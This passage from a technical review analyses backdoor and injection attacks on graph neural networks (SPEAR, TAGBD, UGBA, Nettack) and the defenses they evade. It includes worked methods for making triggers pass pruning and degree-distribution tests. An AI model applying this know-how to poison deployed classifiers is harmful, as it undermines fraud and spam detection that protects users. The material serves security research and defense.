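SPEAR then picks one set of features and uses it for every node. Ding and colleagues argue that ranking the features separately for each node, as GraphLIME and GNNExplainer do, would be too slow, and that a trigger whose position keeps changing would be harder for the model to learn.

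Each feature's rank depends on how much it helps the clean GCN. The model's predictive power r(S) is a constant minus its total loss on the labeled nodes when it uses only the features in set S. A feature's importance is its Shapley value, which is the average increase in r when the feature is added to a set of other features. The average covers all possible sets and gives every set size equal weight.

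Suppose there are only two features, and r is 0 with neither, 6 with feature 1 alone, 4 with feature 2 alone, and 7 with both. Feature 1 adds 6 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so its importance is the average, 4.5. Feature 2 adds 4 when first and 1 when second, so its importance is 2.5. Averaging over both orders avoids giving either feature all the credit for information they share. With Pubmed's 500 features, the exact average would cover 2⁴⁹⁹ sets for each feature, so any practical implementation has to approximate it.

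The attacker excludes any features that are off-limits, such as credit records in a financial network, and uses the most important of the rest for the trigger. The budget is 2% of the features or five, whichever is larger. That is about 29 of Cora's 1,433 features, 10 of Pubmed's 500 and 5 of OGB-arxiv's 128.

SPEAR therefore chooses the most important features, even though the least important ones worked better in the GNNExplainer study. The two results are compatible because the trigger in that study set each chosen feature to 1, which can't remove a word that is already there, while SPEAR can raise or lower a value and so cancel evidence for the true class. SPEAR also changes far fewer features, so each one has to matter more. But Ding and colleagues compared their choice only with random features, so it is unclear whether the least important ones would work as well for SPEAR.

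### SPEAR: generating the trigger

A small neural network generates the values. Its input is the node's representation from the surrogate GCN, which already combines the node's features with its neighbors', and its output is a change for each selected feature:

new features = x(v) + T(h(v))

T is the generator and h(v) is the representation. All other features stay unchanged. The trigger positions are the same at every node, but the values depend on the node and its surroundings.

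This information is useful to the generator because the trigger has to outweigh whatever class the other nodes favor, and in the two-layer tree with four neighbors per node, those nodes contribute 80% of the weight at the target. Without it, the generator has to infer that class from the target's features alone.

The attacker trains the generator and the surrogate in turn, much as in UGBA, with one to three surrogate steps for each generator step. The generator's loss also includes a term meant to keep each poisoned node similar to its original self:

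−log(1 + α (1 − cosine similarity))

The sign in this formula seems to be wrong. With α = 1, the term is 0 when the features are unchanged and −0.69 when the new features have nothing in common with the old ones. Since training minimizes the loss, the printed formula would favor large changes. Dropping the minus sign would give the effect that Ding and colleagues describe, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

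The budget limits how many features change, but only this similarity term limits how much they change. Ding and colleagues don't report the size of the changes, so "5 of 128 features" could mean five slight adjustments or five extreme values. The method also doesn't keep Cora's features binary, so a word feature in a triggered document may have a value such as 0.4 instead of 0 or 1.

### SPEAR: results and ablations

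In the tests without a defense, the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the training nodes, about 680 on OGB-arxiv. The other attacks poisoned the same number of nodes and could set every feature of three trigger nodes per target. The table also includes an ablation, which tests how much the neighbors' features contribute by giving the generator only the node's own features.

| Dataset | Features changed | SPEAR | UGBA | SPEAR without neighborhood information | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy with SPEAR |
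|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | about 29 | 98.9% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| Pubmed | 10 | 95.0% | 93.2% | 90.6% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| OGB-arxiv | 5 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 65.6% | 66.9% |

Changing a few of the target node's features works as well as adding three nodes. The attack also transfers between architectures. With a GCN as the surrogate, SPEAR's success rate on OGB-arxiv was 96.9% against GAT and 97.9% against GraphSAGE.

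Neighborhood information matters most on Cora, where removing it lowers the success rate by more than 22 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that Cora's simple structure and similar neighbors let the generator extract more from a node's neighborhood. On OGB-arxiv, removing it lowers the rate by only about one point.

They also tested choosing the nodes at random and choosing the features at random. Each change lowered the success rate on all three datasets. Careful feature selection helped more when there were more features to choose from, as one would expect, since a random pick is then more likely to land on irrelevant words.

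SPEAR needs few poisoned nodes. Its success rate stayed above 89% on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv when the attacker poisoned only 0.05% of the training nodes (about 8 and 68 nodes, respectively). The attack also remained highly effective on OGB-arxiv when it changed a single feature. However, SPEAR does not limit the size of the change, which matters most when only one feature is changed.

Another test restricted which attributes the attacker could edit. With 95% of them off-limits, SPEAR still succeeded about 95% of the time on all three datasets, while UGBA fell to 72% on Pubmed and 70% on OGB-arxiv. This comparison is unfair to UGBA because its attacker creates the trigger nodes and would normally be free to set all their attributes.

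Training the generator takes only about 8 seconds on Pubmed. However, Ding and colleagues used different settings for different victim models, including the strength of the similarity term and the number of poisoned nodes. A gray-box attacker wouldn't know which settings to use.

### Editing text instead of features

In practice, attackers rarely edit feature vectors directly. On OGB-arxiv, where the features are averaged word embeddings, adding one word usually changes all 128 feature values, so an attacker can't simply adjust the five that SPEAR selects.

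*Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents TAGBD, an attack that generates trigger text. It applies to graphs whose nodes contain text that an encoder turns into feature vectors. The attacker edits the text of the poisoned nodes, labels those nodes with the target class and leaves all links unchanged.

Like SPEAR, TAGBD starts by training a surrogate GNN and selecting the nodes whose predicted classes are most uncertain, with at least one from every class. A generator uses the surrogate's representation of each node to produce a new text embedding, which a decoder converts into readable text. The attacker either replaces the node's original text with the new text or appends the new text to it. The attacker trains the generator to push nodes toward the target class, preserve accuracy on clean nodes and keep the new text similar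 in meaning to the old.

Converting the generator's embedding to text is the difficult part. The victim encodes that text again, so the attack works only if the text preserves enough of the original embedding. Luo and colleagues compared three ways of encoding and decoding text on Cora.

| Text model | Success, overwriting | Success, appending |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 50.9% | 18.8% |
| GTR-T5 | 98.5% | 95.6% |
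| Sonar | 100% | 99.96% |

GTR-T5 and Sonar are neural text models. With a bag of words, appending the trigger barely beats 14%, the average success rate expected with seven classes if the trigger had no effect. So TAGBD depends heavily on a good text model, and its high success rates may not carry over to victims that use a different encoder from the attacker's.

The main experiments all used Sonar, and the attacker poisoned 1% of the unlabeled training nodes. On Cora, Pubmed and the arXiv network, overwriting succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, and appending succeeded between 96.5% and 99.6% of the time. On the arXiv network, the success rate stayed above 97% when the victim used GCN, GraphSAGE or GAT.

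In Cora, the appended text can be nearly as long as the original, or longer, although Luo and colleagues call it a "short phrase". Cora's texts average 138 words. The experiments allow additions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and appending needs about 128 to reach its full strength. The attacker can also write a different text for each node, which makes the trigger harder to find by searching for a repeated phrase.

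The naturalness of the texts is measured by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. With Sonar on Cora, overwriting gives a perplexity of 175 and appending gives 95. But the appended version still contains the original text, so its lower score partly reflects words the attacker didn't write.

The clean-accuracy figures are less reliable than the success rates. Accuracy rises from 77.8% for the clean model to 86.7% for the backdoored one on Cora, and from 81.6% to 93.1% on Pubmed. A backdoor shouldn't improve a classifier this much, so the clean model probably had different features or settings. On the arXiv network, accuracy with overwriting is 59.7% in the main comparison but 86.4% for a GCN in the cross-architecture test. These figures can't show whether TAGBD preserves normal accuracy.

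### Control of the target versus unchanged links

Feature triggers require the attacker to control the target's own attributes, which is the main objection to them. An attacker who owns the target already has this control. Luo and colleagues give the example of a forum that uses a GNN to flag suspicious accounts. A spammer who wants an account to pass as normal can't easily change who interacts with it but can write anything in its profile.

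Feature triggers are harder to place during training than at test time. SPEAR and TAGBD select the most uncertain unlabeled nodes in the whole training graph, and the attacker would need to edit every node selected. UGBA also selects from the whole graph, but it only needs to link new nodes to the selected ones. A forum spammer would have to poison accounts they already own, which may not be the most useful ones. SPEAR's version with randomly chosen nodes is closer to this, although one person's accounts are not really a random sample either.

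The attacker also needs the poisoned nodes to be labeled with the target class. In the forum example, this could happen without tampering with labels if the attacker runs some well-behaved accounts that contain the trigger and moderators correctly label them as normal. The experiments with SPEAR and TAGBD use false labels, so they don't test this variant. *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, 2025) describes a backdoor that keeps the correct labels.

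A feature-only attack adds no link for a defender to find and remove. Pan and colleagues dropped links around SPEAR's poisoned nodes and found that predictions for those nodes varied no more than predictions for clean nodes. In Ding and colleagues' own tests, SPEAR kept a success rate of at least 88% under three defenses that remove or drop links.

Leaving the target's links in place is an advantage over adding trigger nodes for an attacker who owns the target and enough training nodes. But a large enough edit to the target's features can still expose the trigger, because the target keeps its old neighbors and its existing links then look as unusual as a new one.

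## Constraints on feature similarity and homophily

In many graphs, linked nodes tend to resemble each other, a property called homophily. Papers, for example, often cite papers on the same subject. A defender can therefore search for triggers by comparing the feature vectors of linked nodes and flagging pairs that are very different. The similarity term in UGBA, the trigger-node attack by Dai and colleagues, is designed to get triggers past this check.

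### Label homophily and feature homophily

Label homophily is usually the share of links that join two nodes of the same class. Feature homophily compares feature vectors instead, typically by cosine similarity:

sim(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The lengths of the vectors do not affect the result.

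Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, used features because an attacker doesn't know all the labels. (This is a different group from the one that devised the neighboring backdoor.) Their edge-centered measure is the similarity of two linked nodes:

h(u, v) = sim(x(u), x(v))

Their node-centered measure compares a node with all its neighbors at once:

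h(u) = sim(x(u), r(u)), where r(u) = Σⱼ x(j) / √(d(j) · d(u))

The sum runs over the neighbors j of u. They preferred this version because it weights neighbors much as a GCN does.

Link similarity and node-centered homophily can disagree about the same link. For example, a node with features (1, 0) might have two neighbors of equal degree, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its links to them have similarities of 1 and 0, respectively. The sum of the neighbors' features points along (1, 1), so the node-centered homophily is 0.71, which barely reflects the dissimilar link.

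Label homophily and feature homophily can also differ within the same graph. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured a label homophily of 0.78 but an average feature homophily of only 0.31 in a network of Reddit posts, and 0.65 and 0.86 in OGB-arxiv. Feature homophily also depends on how the features are encoded. The same group measured 0.59 on a version of Cora with continuous features, while Pan and colleagues measured 0.18 for clean nodes on Cora. A similarity of 0.5 can therefore be high in one dataset and low in another.

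### Why injected nodes lower homophily more than new links do

Chen, Yang and colleagues studied evasion attacks, which act only at test time, rather than backdoors. They count any misclassification as a success. The attacker either edits the existing graph, for example by adding links between real nodes, or injects new nodes.

Suppose an editing attack adds a link between nodes u and v. An injection attack can imitate it by linking a new node w to both and choosing w's features so that the prediction for u comes out the same. In a one-layer linear GCN, those features are

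x(w) = √(3 / d(v)) x(v)

where 3 is w's number of links and d(v) is v's number of links after the attack, both with self-links. So w starts as a scaled copy of v and is exactly as similar to u as v is.

But the editing attack must use v's features as they are, while the injection attack can keep improving w's. Injection is therefore at least as harmful when there is no defense. Improving w's features also makes w less like u, because features that are evidence against u's class tend to be the opposite of u's own.

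The written proof assumes that a node's features encode only its class. It works through the case of two classes, with features (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their similarity is already −1 and can't fall, so three classes show the effect better. With three, a node u of class 1 has features (1, −½, −½) and a node v of class 2 has (−½, 1, −½), so a new link between them has a similarity of −0.5. If the model's weights match each feature to its class, the injection attack lowers the first feature of the injected node w and raises the other two. Features must stay within the range found in the data, so w ends at (−½, 1, 1), and its similarity to u is −0.82.

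Real features carry much more information than the class, so the proof doesn't guarantee the same result for them, but the experiments are consistent with it. Chen, Yang and colleagues plotted the distribution of node homophily and found that editing links changed it only a little, while injection produced a separate group of nodes far outside the original range.

A defender can exploit this gap by pruning every link whose similarity is no higher than the lowest value in the clean graph, which is more likely to remove an injected link than an edited one. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that injection then does no more harm than editing. Their proof is convincing when pruning removes the injected link. For the case where both links survive, they say only that it is unlikely, because the attacker would have optimized w further. But this case does arise when an attacker deliberately stops optimizing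 early.

### Adding homophily to the attack's objective

Their harmonious adversarial objective makes the attacker stop early. The attacker minimizes

attack loss − λ · (average h(w) over the injected nodes w)

where the attack loss is low when the model misclassifies its targets. The added term rewards injected nodes that resemble their neighbors, and λ sets its weight. Chen, Yang and colleagues decided against a hard limit on homophily because an unconstrained attack would break it with every injected link, and enforcing the limit afterwards would delete them all.

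They tested the objective against "homophily defenders", models that ignore dissimilar neighbors during message passing. The table gives the accuracy of the best such model, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. PGD places its links at random and optimizes the features by gradient, while TDGIA chooses its links with a heuristic. The last column is for a plain neural network that ignores links.

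| Dataset | No attack | PGD | PGD with homophily term | TDGIA | TDGIA with homophily term | No links used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.1% | 52.6% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 84.9% | 79.3% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| OGB-arxiv | 70.8% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 52.5% |

The attacks lower the best defender's accuracy by less than 9 points without the term, but adding it to TDGIA makes the defended models less accurate than a model that uses no graph. An improved version of TDGIA lowers accuracy on Cora to 42.2%.

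These attacks have large budgets. On Cora, the attacker injects 60 nodes with up to 20 links each, which adds 23% to the graph's links. The term helps mainly by defeating pruning, and against a plain GCN it makes the attack slightly weaker. Averaged over all the models tested, including undefended ones, it lowered accuracy on Cora from 61.1% to 56.6% for PGD and from 66.9% to 65.2% for TDGIA.

Chen, Yang and colleagues chose test-time attacks partly because they considered poisoning too hard to judge. In a test-time attack, the defender can compare new data with a clean training graph, but poisoning removes that reference. Training accuracy doesn't reveal poisoning either, since a two-layer GCN reached nearly 100% on Cora even with entirely random labels. Backdoor researchers took up the same problem of dissimilar links in the poisoning setting, which is harder for the defender and also lets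 the attacker influence what the model learns about the injected nodes.

### Prune and Prune+LD

Dai and colleagues proposed two simple defenses. Prune removes the links between nodes with the lowest cosine similarity. Prune+LD (label discarding) also discards the labels of the nodes at both ends of each removed link. Pruning alone can detach a trigger but leaves the poisoned node in the training data with its false label.

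They first tried both on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes and a GraphSAGE model, removing the 10% of links that joined the least similar nodes. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defense | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 61.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| SBA-Gen | 70.8% | 31.2% | 15.3% |
| GTA | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

GTA, which optimizes its triggers, is the strongest attack when there is no defense and the weakest under pruning. The random triggers of the two SBA attacks survive pruning more often. This fits the argument about injected nodes, because optimizing only for the attack makes the features less similar to the target's, while random features keep some resemblance to real ones.

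Most of the links that Prune removes are real. It removes 10% of the training graph's links, which is tens of thousands, while the 2,400 triggers have at most four links each, or 9,600 in total. Pruning lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 64.5% on the graph poisoned by GTA and from 65.5% to 62.2% on the clean graph. Dai and colleagues call the effect on accuracy negligible, which is fair for the poisoned graph but not for the clean one.

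### UGBA's similarity loss

To get past pruning, UGBA requires every link inside the trigger, and the link that attaches it to the target, to have a cosine similarity of at least T. The generator's training enforces this with a penalty:

penalty = Σ max(0, T − sim(x(j), x(k)))

The sum covers every trigger link (j, k) that the generator would create for each node in the training graph. The attacker adds the penalty, weighted by β, to the attack loss.

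For example, suppose T = 0.8 and the target has features (3, 4). The generator attaches trigger node A, with features (4, 3), to the target and links a second trigger node B, with features (4, −3), to A.

- Target and A: the similarity is (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 0.96, which is above T, so the penalty is 0.
- A and B: the similarity is (4·4 − 3·3) / (5·5) = 0.28, so the penalty is 0.8 − 0.28 = 0.52.

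Training now pushes the generator to make A and B more alike. If B becomes (5, 0), its similarity to A is exactly 0.8 and the penalty falls to zero. B's similarity to the target is only 0.6, but the loss doesn't include that pair because they share no link. In a chain, each trigger node can therefore differ more from the target than the one before. The second node's similarity to the target can be as low as 0.28 when T = 0.8 and −0.5 when T = 0.5.

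The harmonious objective rewards extra homophily without limit, whereas UGBA's penalty stops once a link's similarity reaches T, so the attacker gives up no more attack strength than necessary. UGBA also checks each link separately, as Prune does, so high similarity on some links can't make up for low similarity on another. The constraint is still soft, because a small penalty can remain after training if it allows a stronger attack.

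### UGBA under pruning

In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues set each graph's pruning threshold to remove about 10% of the links. The success rates are again averages over the three architectures.

| Dataset | Pruning threshold | UGBA's T | GTA, Prune | UGBA, no defense | UGBA, Prune | UGBA, Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | about 0.1 | 0.5 | 17.63% | 96.95% | 98.89% | 95.30% |
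| Pubmed | about 0.2 | 0.5 | 28.10% | 92.27% | 92.87% | 93.06% |
| Flickr | about 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.00% | 97.43% | 90.34% | 96.81% |
| OGB-arxiv | about 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.01% | 96.59% | 93.07% | 90.95% |

UGBA keeps a success rate of at least 90% in every case, while GTA almost stops working. GTA still scores 18% on Cora and 28% on Pubmed, but the much weaker SBA attacks score 17–20% and 22% there under the same defense, so the model would probably assign most of these nodes to the target class even without the trigger.

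UGBA does slightly better on Cora with pruning than without it. Pruning removes some of the target's real neighbors and leaves the trigger, which then has more influence. The exact figure of 98.89% is less certain. The separate results for the three architectures are all 99.6%, and the GraphSAGE and GAT entries are identical down to the standard deviations, so one of them is probably a copying error. The drop on Flickr comes from GAT alone, where the attack's success rate averaged 72.2% and varied widely between runs.

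On OGB-arxiv, Prune+LD lowered the attack success rate more for one trigger node (from 83.0% to 65.2%) than for two (from 98.9% to 94.0%).

Dai and colleagues also trained UGBA with β = 0, which removes only the constraint. Under Prune+LD, the full version did much better on both Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. This is the best evidence that the constraint itself defeats pruning, since the comparison with GTA also involves a different choice of poisoned nodes. A plot of link similarities on OGB-arxiv fits this explanation, with low similarities for GTA's trigger links and similarities for UGBA's that lie among those of the clean links.

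Dai and colleagues then varied T, again under Prune+LD. The attack needed a T above the defender's thresholds, which were 0.2 on Pubmed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. They suggest setting T according to the average similarity of linked nodes in the dataset, which the attacker can measure. But a defender can also raise the threshold. On OGB-arxiv, the attacker's T of 0.8 leaves almost no margin, so a defender willing to lose more than 10% of the links might remove many of UGBA's triggers. The experiments don't test this.

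UGBA also withstood defenses from the research on test-time attacks. Against GNNGuard, which reduces the influence of dissimilar neighbors, it succeeded 96.9% of the time on OGB-arxiv, compared with 42.3% for TDGIA and 42.6% for AGIA, an attack by Chen, Yang and colleagues. UGBA has an advantage unrelated to similarity, because it poisons the training data and the other two attacks do not. The description of AGIA in this comparison also omits the homophily term, which was designed for defenses like GNNGuard.

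### How a similar node can still change the prediction

UGBA needs trigger nodes that resemble the target node but support the target class t, even though a similar node would normally support the target node's current class c. In the two-dimensional example, suppose each unit of the first feature adds one point to the score for t, and each unit of the second adds one point to the score for c. The target node (3, 4) then scores one point higher for c, while trigger node A, (4, 3), scores one point higher for t, although their cosine similarity is 0.96. This is possible because cosine similarity compares the whole vectors, while the prediction depends only on the differences that matter to the classifier.

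This has a limit. If the target is (0, 5), it contains only evidence for c. With T = 0.8, the allowed direction most favorable to t is that of (3, 4), and even this favors c. More generally, in the simplified linear GNN, let w(c) and w(t) be the class vectors that produce the scores. A directly attached trigger node can favor t over c only if

sim(x(v), w(c) − w(t)) < √(1 − T²)

For T = 0.8 the right-hand side is 0.6, and for T = 0.5 it is about 0.87. Real feature vectors have hundreds of entries, many of which do little to distinguish any one pair of classes, so most targets probably meet this condition. The proof about injected nodes assumed features that encode only the class, which have no such entries. In that setting, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that an effective injected node needs a negative similarity to its target. The required similarity is even lower for targets with more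 links or higher homophily.

A longer trigger vector can strengthen the push toward a class but can't reverse it. If A becomes (40, 30), its similarity to the target is still 0.96, but it favors t by 10 instead of 1. For the target (0, 5), lengthening the trigger node's vector (3, 4) only adds evidence for c.

It is unclear how much UGBA relies on the length of its feature vectors, because Dai and colleagues report no feature norms. Its generator produces features through a linear layer with no stated upper limit, and neither of its losses penalizes long vectors. Chen, Yang and colleagues, by contrast, kept every injected feature within the range of the real ones. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found on Pubmed that UGBA's triggers can be outliers despite their similarity, but this could be due to their length, their direction or both.

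The indirect evidence is better for SPEAR, the feature-trigger attack. On OGB-arxiv, Pan and colleagues measured an average feature homophily of 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for SPEAR's poisoned nodes. If SPEAR changed only five of the 128 features, as in its original tests, the changes must have been large, with a combined length probably at least equal to that of the original feature vector.

Poisoning gives UGBA another source of influence, because the model can learn to associate class t with any component of the trigger that clean nodes lack. The constraint limits the relative size of this component, but at a similarity of 0.8, the part of the trigger node's feature vector perpendicular to the target's features is still 60% as long as the whole vector.

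If this explanation is right, the triggers should have something in common. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that on Cora, UGBA's trigger nodes resembled their targets but were also more similar to each other than clean nodes are, and resembled distant nodes as well as nearby ones. One way to produce this pattern is to add a shared signal to something like an average document, which is moderately similar to everything. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it never compares triggers with each other or with nodes they aren't linked to.

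### How much homophily the constraint preserves

Pan and colleagues measured the similarity between each node's features and the aggregated features of its neighbors, and they later use this similarity as a detection signal.

| Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean nodes | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| GTA's trigger nodes | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| UGBA's trigger nodes | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
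| GTA's poisoned nodes | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| UGBA's poisoned nodes | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

UGBA's trigger nodes are slightly below the clean average on all four graphs. The poisoned nodes gain less from the constraint, and nothing on Cora.

The average similarities measured for UGBA's trigger nodes on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr are far below 0.5, which doesn't fit a T of 0.5. If every link of a trigger node has a similarity of at least 0.5, the node's similarity to any positively weighted sum of its neighbors must also be at least 0.5. Pan and colleagues may have used a lower T, or the generator may have produced links below T despite the penalty. The averages may also count trigger nodes without links as zero.

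A trigger that did meet T = 0.5 on Cora would stand out as too similar to its target, since the average clean node there has a homophily of only 0.18. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it sets a minimum similarity but no maximum.

### Graphs whose linked nodes are dissimilar

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested their objective on Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs that mostly link nodes of different classes, with label homophilies of 0.26 and 0.23. On Chameleon, the best homophily defender kept 62.0% accuracy against their improved version of TDGIA, but only 36.9% once they added the homophily term. On Squirrel, the term lowered accuracy under TDGIA from 35.7% to 31.5%. Accuracy on Squirrel was only 37.3% without an attack, which left little room for a larger drop.

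Averaged over all models, the term sometimes weakened the attack. On Chameleon, average accuracy under PGD was 33.2% without the term and 38.0% with it.

However, these graphs don't test the constraint on dissimilar features. Their average feature homophilies are 0.62 and 0.58, about twice that of the Reddit graph. Their linked nodes belong to different classes but still have similar features, so comparing features remains a sensible check for the defender and constraint for the attacker.

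In a graph where linked nodes normally have dissimilar features, Prune would mostly remove ordinary links, and a high T would make a trigger more conspicuous. The attacker would do better to match the usual range of similarities than to maximize similarity. Dai and colleagues tested UGBA only on three citation networks and Flickr, so its performance on such a graph is unknown.

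## Constraints on degree and feature distributions

Prune compares the two nodes joined by a link. A defender can also examine a node on its own and check whether it has a plausible number of links, whether its features usually occur together, and whether its feature vector resembles those of other nodes.

### The degree test

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* introduced a test of the degree distribution as part of Nettack, an attack that changes the links and features of existing nodes. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann argued that limiting the number of changes may not keep an attack unnoticed, so it should also preserve the graph's characteristic properties, most prominently its degree distribution. In real networks, this distribution often resembles a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^−α, so most nodes have few links and a few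 have very many.

For a list of n degrees, Nettack estimates the exponent as

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log(dᵢ / (d_min − ½))

The list includes only nodes with at least d_min links. Nettack fits one exponent to the degrees before the attack, one to the degrees after it, and one to both lists combined. Each fit has a log-likelihood l, which is higher the better the power law describes the list. The test statistic is

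Λ = 2 [l(before) + l(after) − l(combined)]

If one shared power law fits almost as well as two separate ones, Λ is close to zero. Nettack accepts a change to the links only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

This threshold is unusually low. Bessi (2015), in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*, proposed the test and showed that Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when both samples come from the same power law. At the usual 5% significance level, the test finds a difference only if Λ exceeds 3.84. Zügner and colleagues reasoned that a person looking for manipulation would accept many false alarms to avoid missing an attack, so they chose a threshold that two samples from the same power law would exceed 95% of the time.

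That percentage assumes independent samples, but the lists before and after an attack share nearly all their nodes, so the real false-alarm rate is unknown. The test also needs the original graph, which the victim of a poisoning attack doesn't have, so it is more useful as a rule for attackers who want to avoid notice than as a defense.

### A worked example

Take a graph of ten nodes with degrees

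1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9

An attacker attaches a chain of three trigger nodes to one of the nodes with two links. That node now has three links, and the trigger nodes have 2, 2 and 1:

1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9, 2, 2, 1

With d_min = 1, the exponent is 1.610 before the attack, 1.641 after it and 1.627 for the combined list. For the log-likelihood, the example uses the standard formula for a power law. (The formula printed in the Nettack paper adds a term that should be subtracted, and its α is one lower than the α defined above.) Most terms then cancel, which leaves

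Λ = 2 [n₁ log(α₁ − 1) + n₂ log(α₂ − 1) − (n₁ + n₂) log(α₃ − 1)]

where 1 stands for before, 2 for after and 3 for combined. With n₁ = 10, n₂ = 13 and unrounded exponents, Λ is 0.014, so the attack fails the test.

But the attacker can fix this by also linking the first and last trigger nodes, which turns the chain into a triangle and gives the trigger nodes degrees 3, 2 and 2. Λ then falls to 0.00003, far below the threshold. The fitted exponent depends only on the average logarithm of the degrees, so the attacker just has to choose links that leave this average almost unchanged.

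The next table shows the same calculation for graphs the size of Cora and OGB-arxiv, with the poisoning budgets that Dai and colleagues used for UGBA. The degrees repeat the ten-node list rather than coming from the datasets.

| Graph | Triggers | Trigger nodes | Added nodes as a share of the graph | Λ, chains | Λ, triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nodes | 1 | 3 | 30% | 0.014 | 0.00003 |
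| Size of Cora (2,708) | 10 | 30 | 1.1% | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| Size of OGB-arxiv (169,343) | 160 | 480 | 0.28% | 0.031 | 0.00007 |

The chains fail by a wider margin in the largest graph, although they make up the smallest share of it. Λ grows roughly with the square of the number of triggers but shrinks only in inverse proportion to the size of the graph. A small share of trigger nodes therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack passes.

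The test has other weaknesses. If d_min is 2, the list excludes trigger nodes with a single link, so only the extra link at each target affects the result. The formula for α is also an approximation that, according to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), is valid when the minimum value is large, but trigger nodes have only a few links. Finally, the test assumes that the degrees follow a power law, an assumption that *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) checks separately by comparing the power-law fit with fits of other distributions.

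### Do backdoor papers test degrees?

The attacks mostly do not constrain changes to the degree distribution. In their experiments, Dai and colleagues limit a trigger to three nodes and compare the similarity of linked nodes, but do not test the degree distribution. UGBA considers degree when selecting nodes, but does so to protect clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue only that a single trigger node has less structural impact than several. The later attack DPGBA, described below, also relies on a three-node limit, although the detector used to test it uses links as well as features.

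*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) criticizes earlier attacks for assuming that a small enough budget makes them unnoticeable. It proposes measuring the change in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar number of links. Nettack's original degree test is still used outside backdoor research. For example, *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) uses Nettack with both its degree test and its rule for features.

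*Structack* (2021), an attack that adds links between existing nodes, suggests also checking the local clustering coefficient, which is the share of a node's pairs of neighbors that are linked. In the triangle trigger above, the second and third nodes each have a coefficient of 1, because their only two neighbors are linked. In the chain, no two neighbors of any trigger node are linked. The triangle passes the degree test, but its clustering coefficients could stand out, especially in a graph with few triangles.

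An attacker can also avoid adding nodes. In the node-classification version of *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, the attacker picks the existing node with the lowest betweenness centrality, so few shortest paths between other nodes run through it, and links it to as many others as the budget allows. With a budget of ten, a node with one link ends up with eleven. In the Cora-sized example, linking it to ten nodes that had two links each gives a Λ of about 0.003, which just passes. The test compares whole distributions, so it can miss a large change at one node.

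### Features that occur together

A similar problem arises with features. Counting how many documents contain each word would miss a document that combines two words no other document uses together. Nettack therefore has a second rule, based on a network of features in which two features are linked if they have occurred at the same node. Adding feature i to node u is acceptable if

p(i) = (1/n) Σⱼ E(i, j) / d(j) > σ

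The sum covers the n features j that node u already has. E(i, j) is 1 if i and j have occurred together and 0 otherwise, and d(j) is the number of features that have occurred with j. The formula gives the probability of reaching i in one random step from one of the node's features. Zügner and colleagues set σ to half the highest possible value. Removing a feature is always allowed, because it creates no new combination.

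For example, suppose a document contains "enzyme", which has occurred with 4 other words, and "method", which has occurred with 100. The word "protein" has occurred with both:

p = ½ (1/4 + 1/100) = 0.13

This is the highest possible value, so σ is 0.065 and the attacker may add "protein". If "galaxy" has occurred only with "method", its probability is ½ × 1/100 = 0.005, which is below σ. A common word like "method" occurs with almost every other word, so co-occurrence with it is weak evidence that a word fits the document.

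Chen and colleagues adapted this idea to the trigger node of their neighboring backdoor, but with a much weaker condition. Their filter allows a feature if it has occurred at least once with at least one feature of the target node. In the example, "galaxy" passes because it has occurred with "method". The filter does not compare the trigger node's features with each other, so a trigger node could combine words that each pass the filter but never occur together in a real document.

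In their experiments, the filter did not significantly lower the success rate on any of the four datasets. They also conclude that the filter greatly improves stealth, but they report only success rates with and without it, which don't measure stealth. Because the condition is so weak, the small drop in success rate may mean only that the filter excludes few useful features.

They also find that, for most nodes, the attack succeeds with no more features than the average node has, so the trigger node need not stand out by its feature count. This partly addresses the concern about the large budgets in their main results. But a defender could also look at which features are present, and a document whose words all point strongly to one class is unusual even if it has a normal number of words.

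Copying a trigger's features from a real node avoids unusual feature combinations within the trigger. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) copies them from a node with many links, partly because such a node has many similar neighbors. The copied features may still clash with the receiving node's other features.

### Evidence that earlier triggers are outliers

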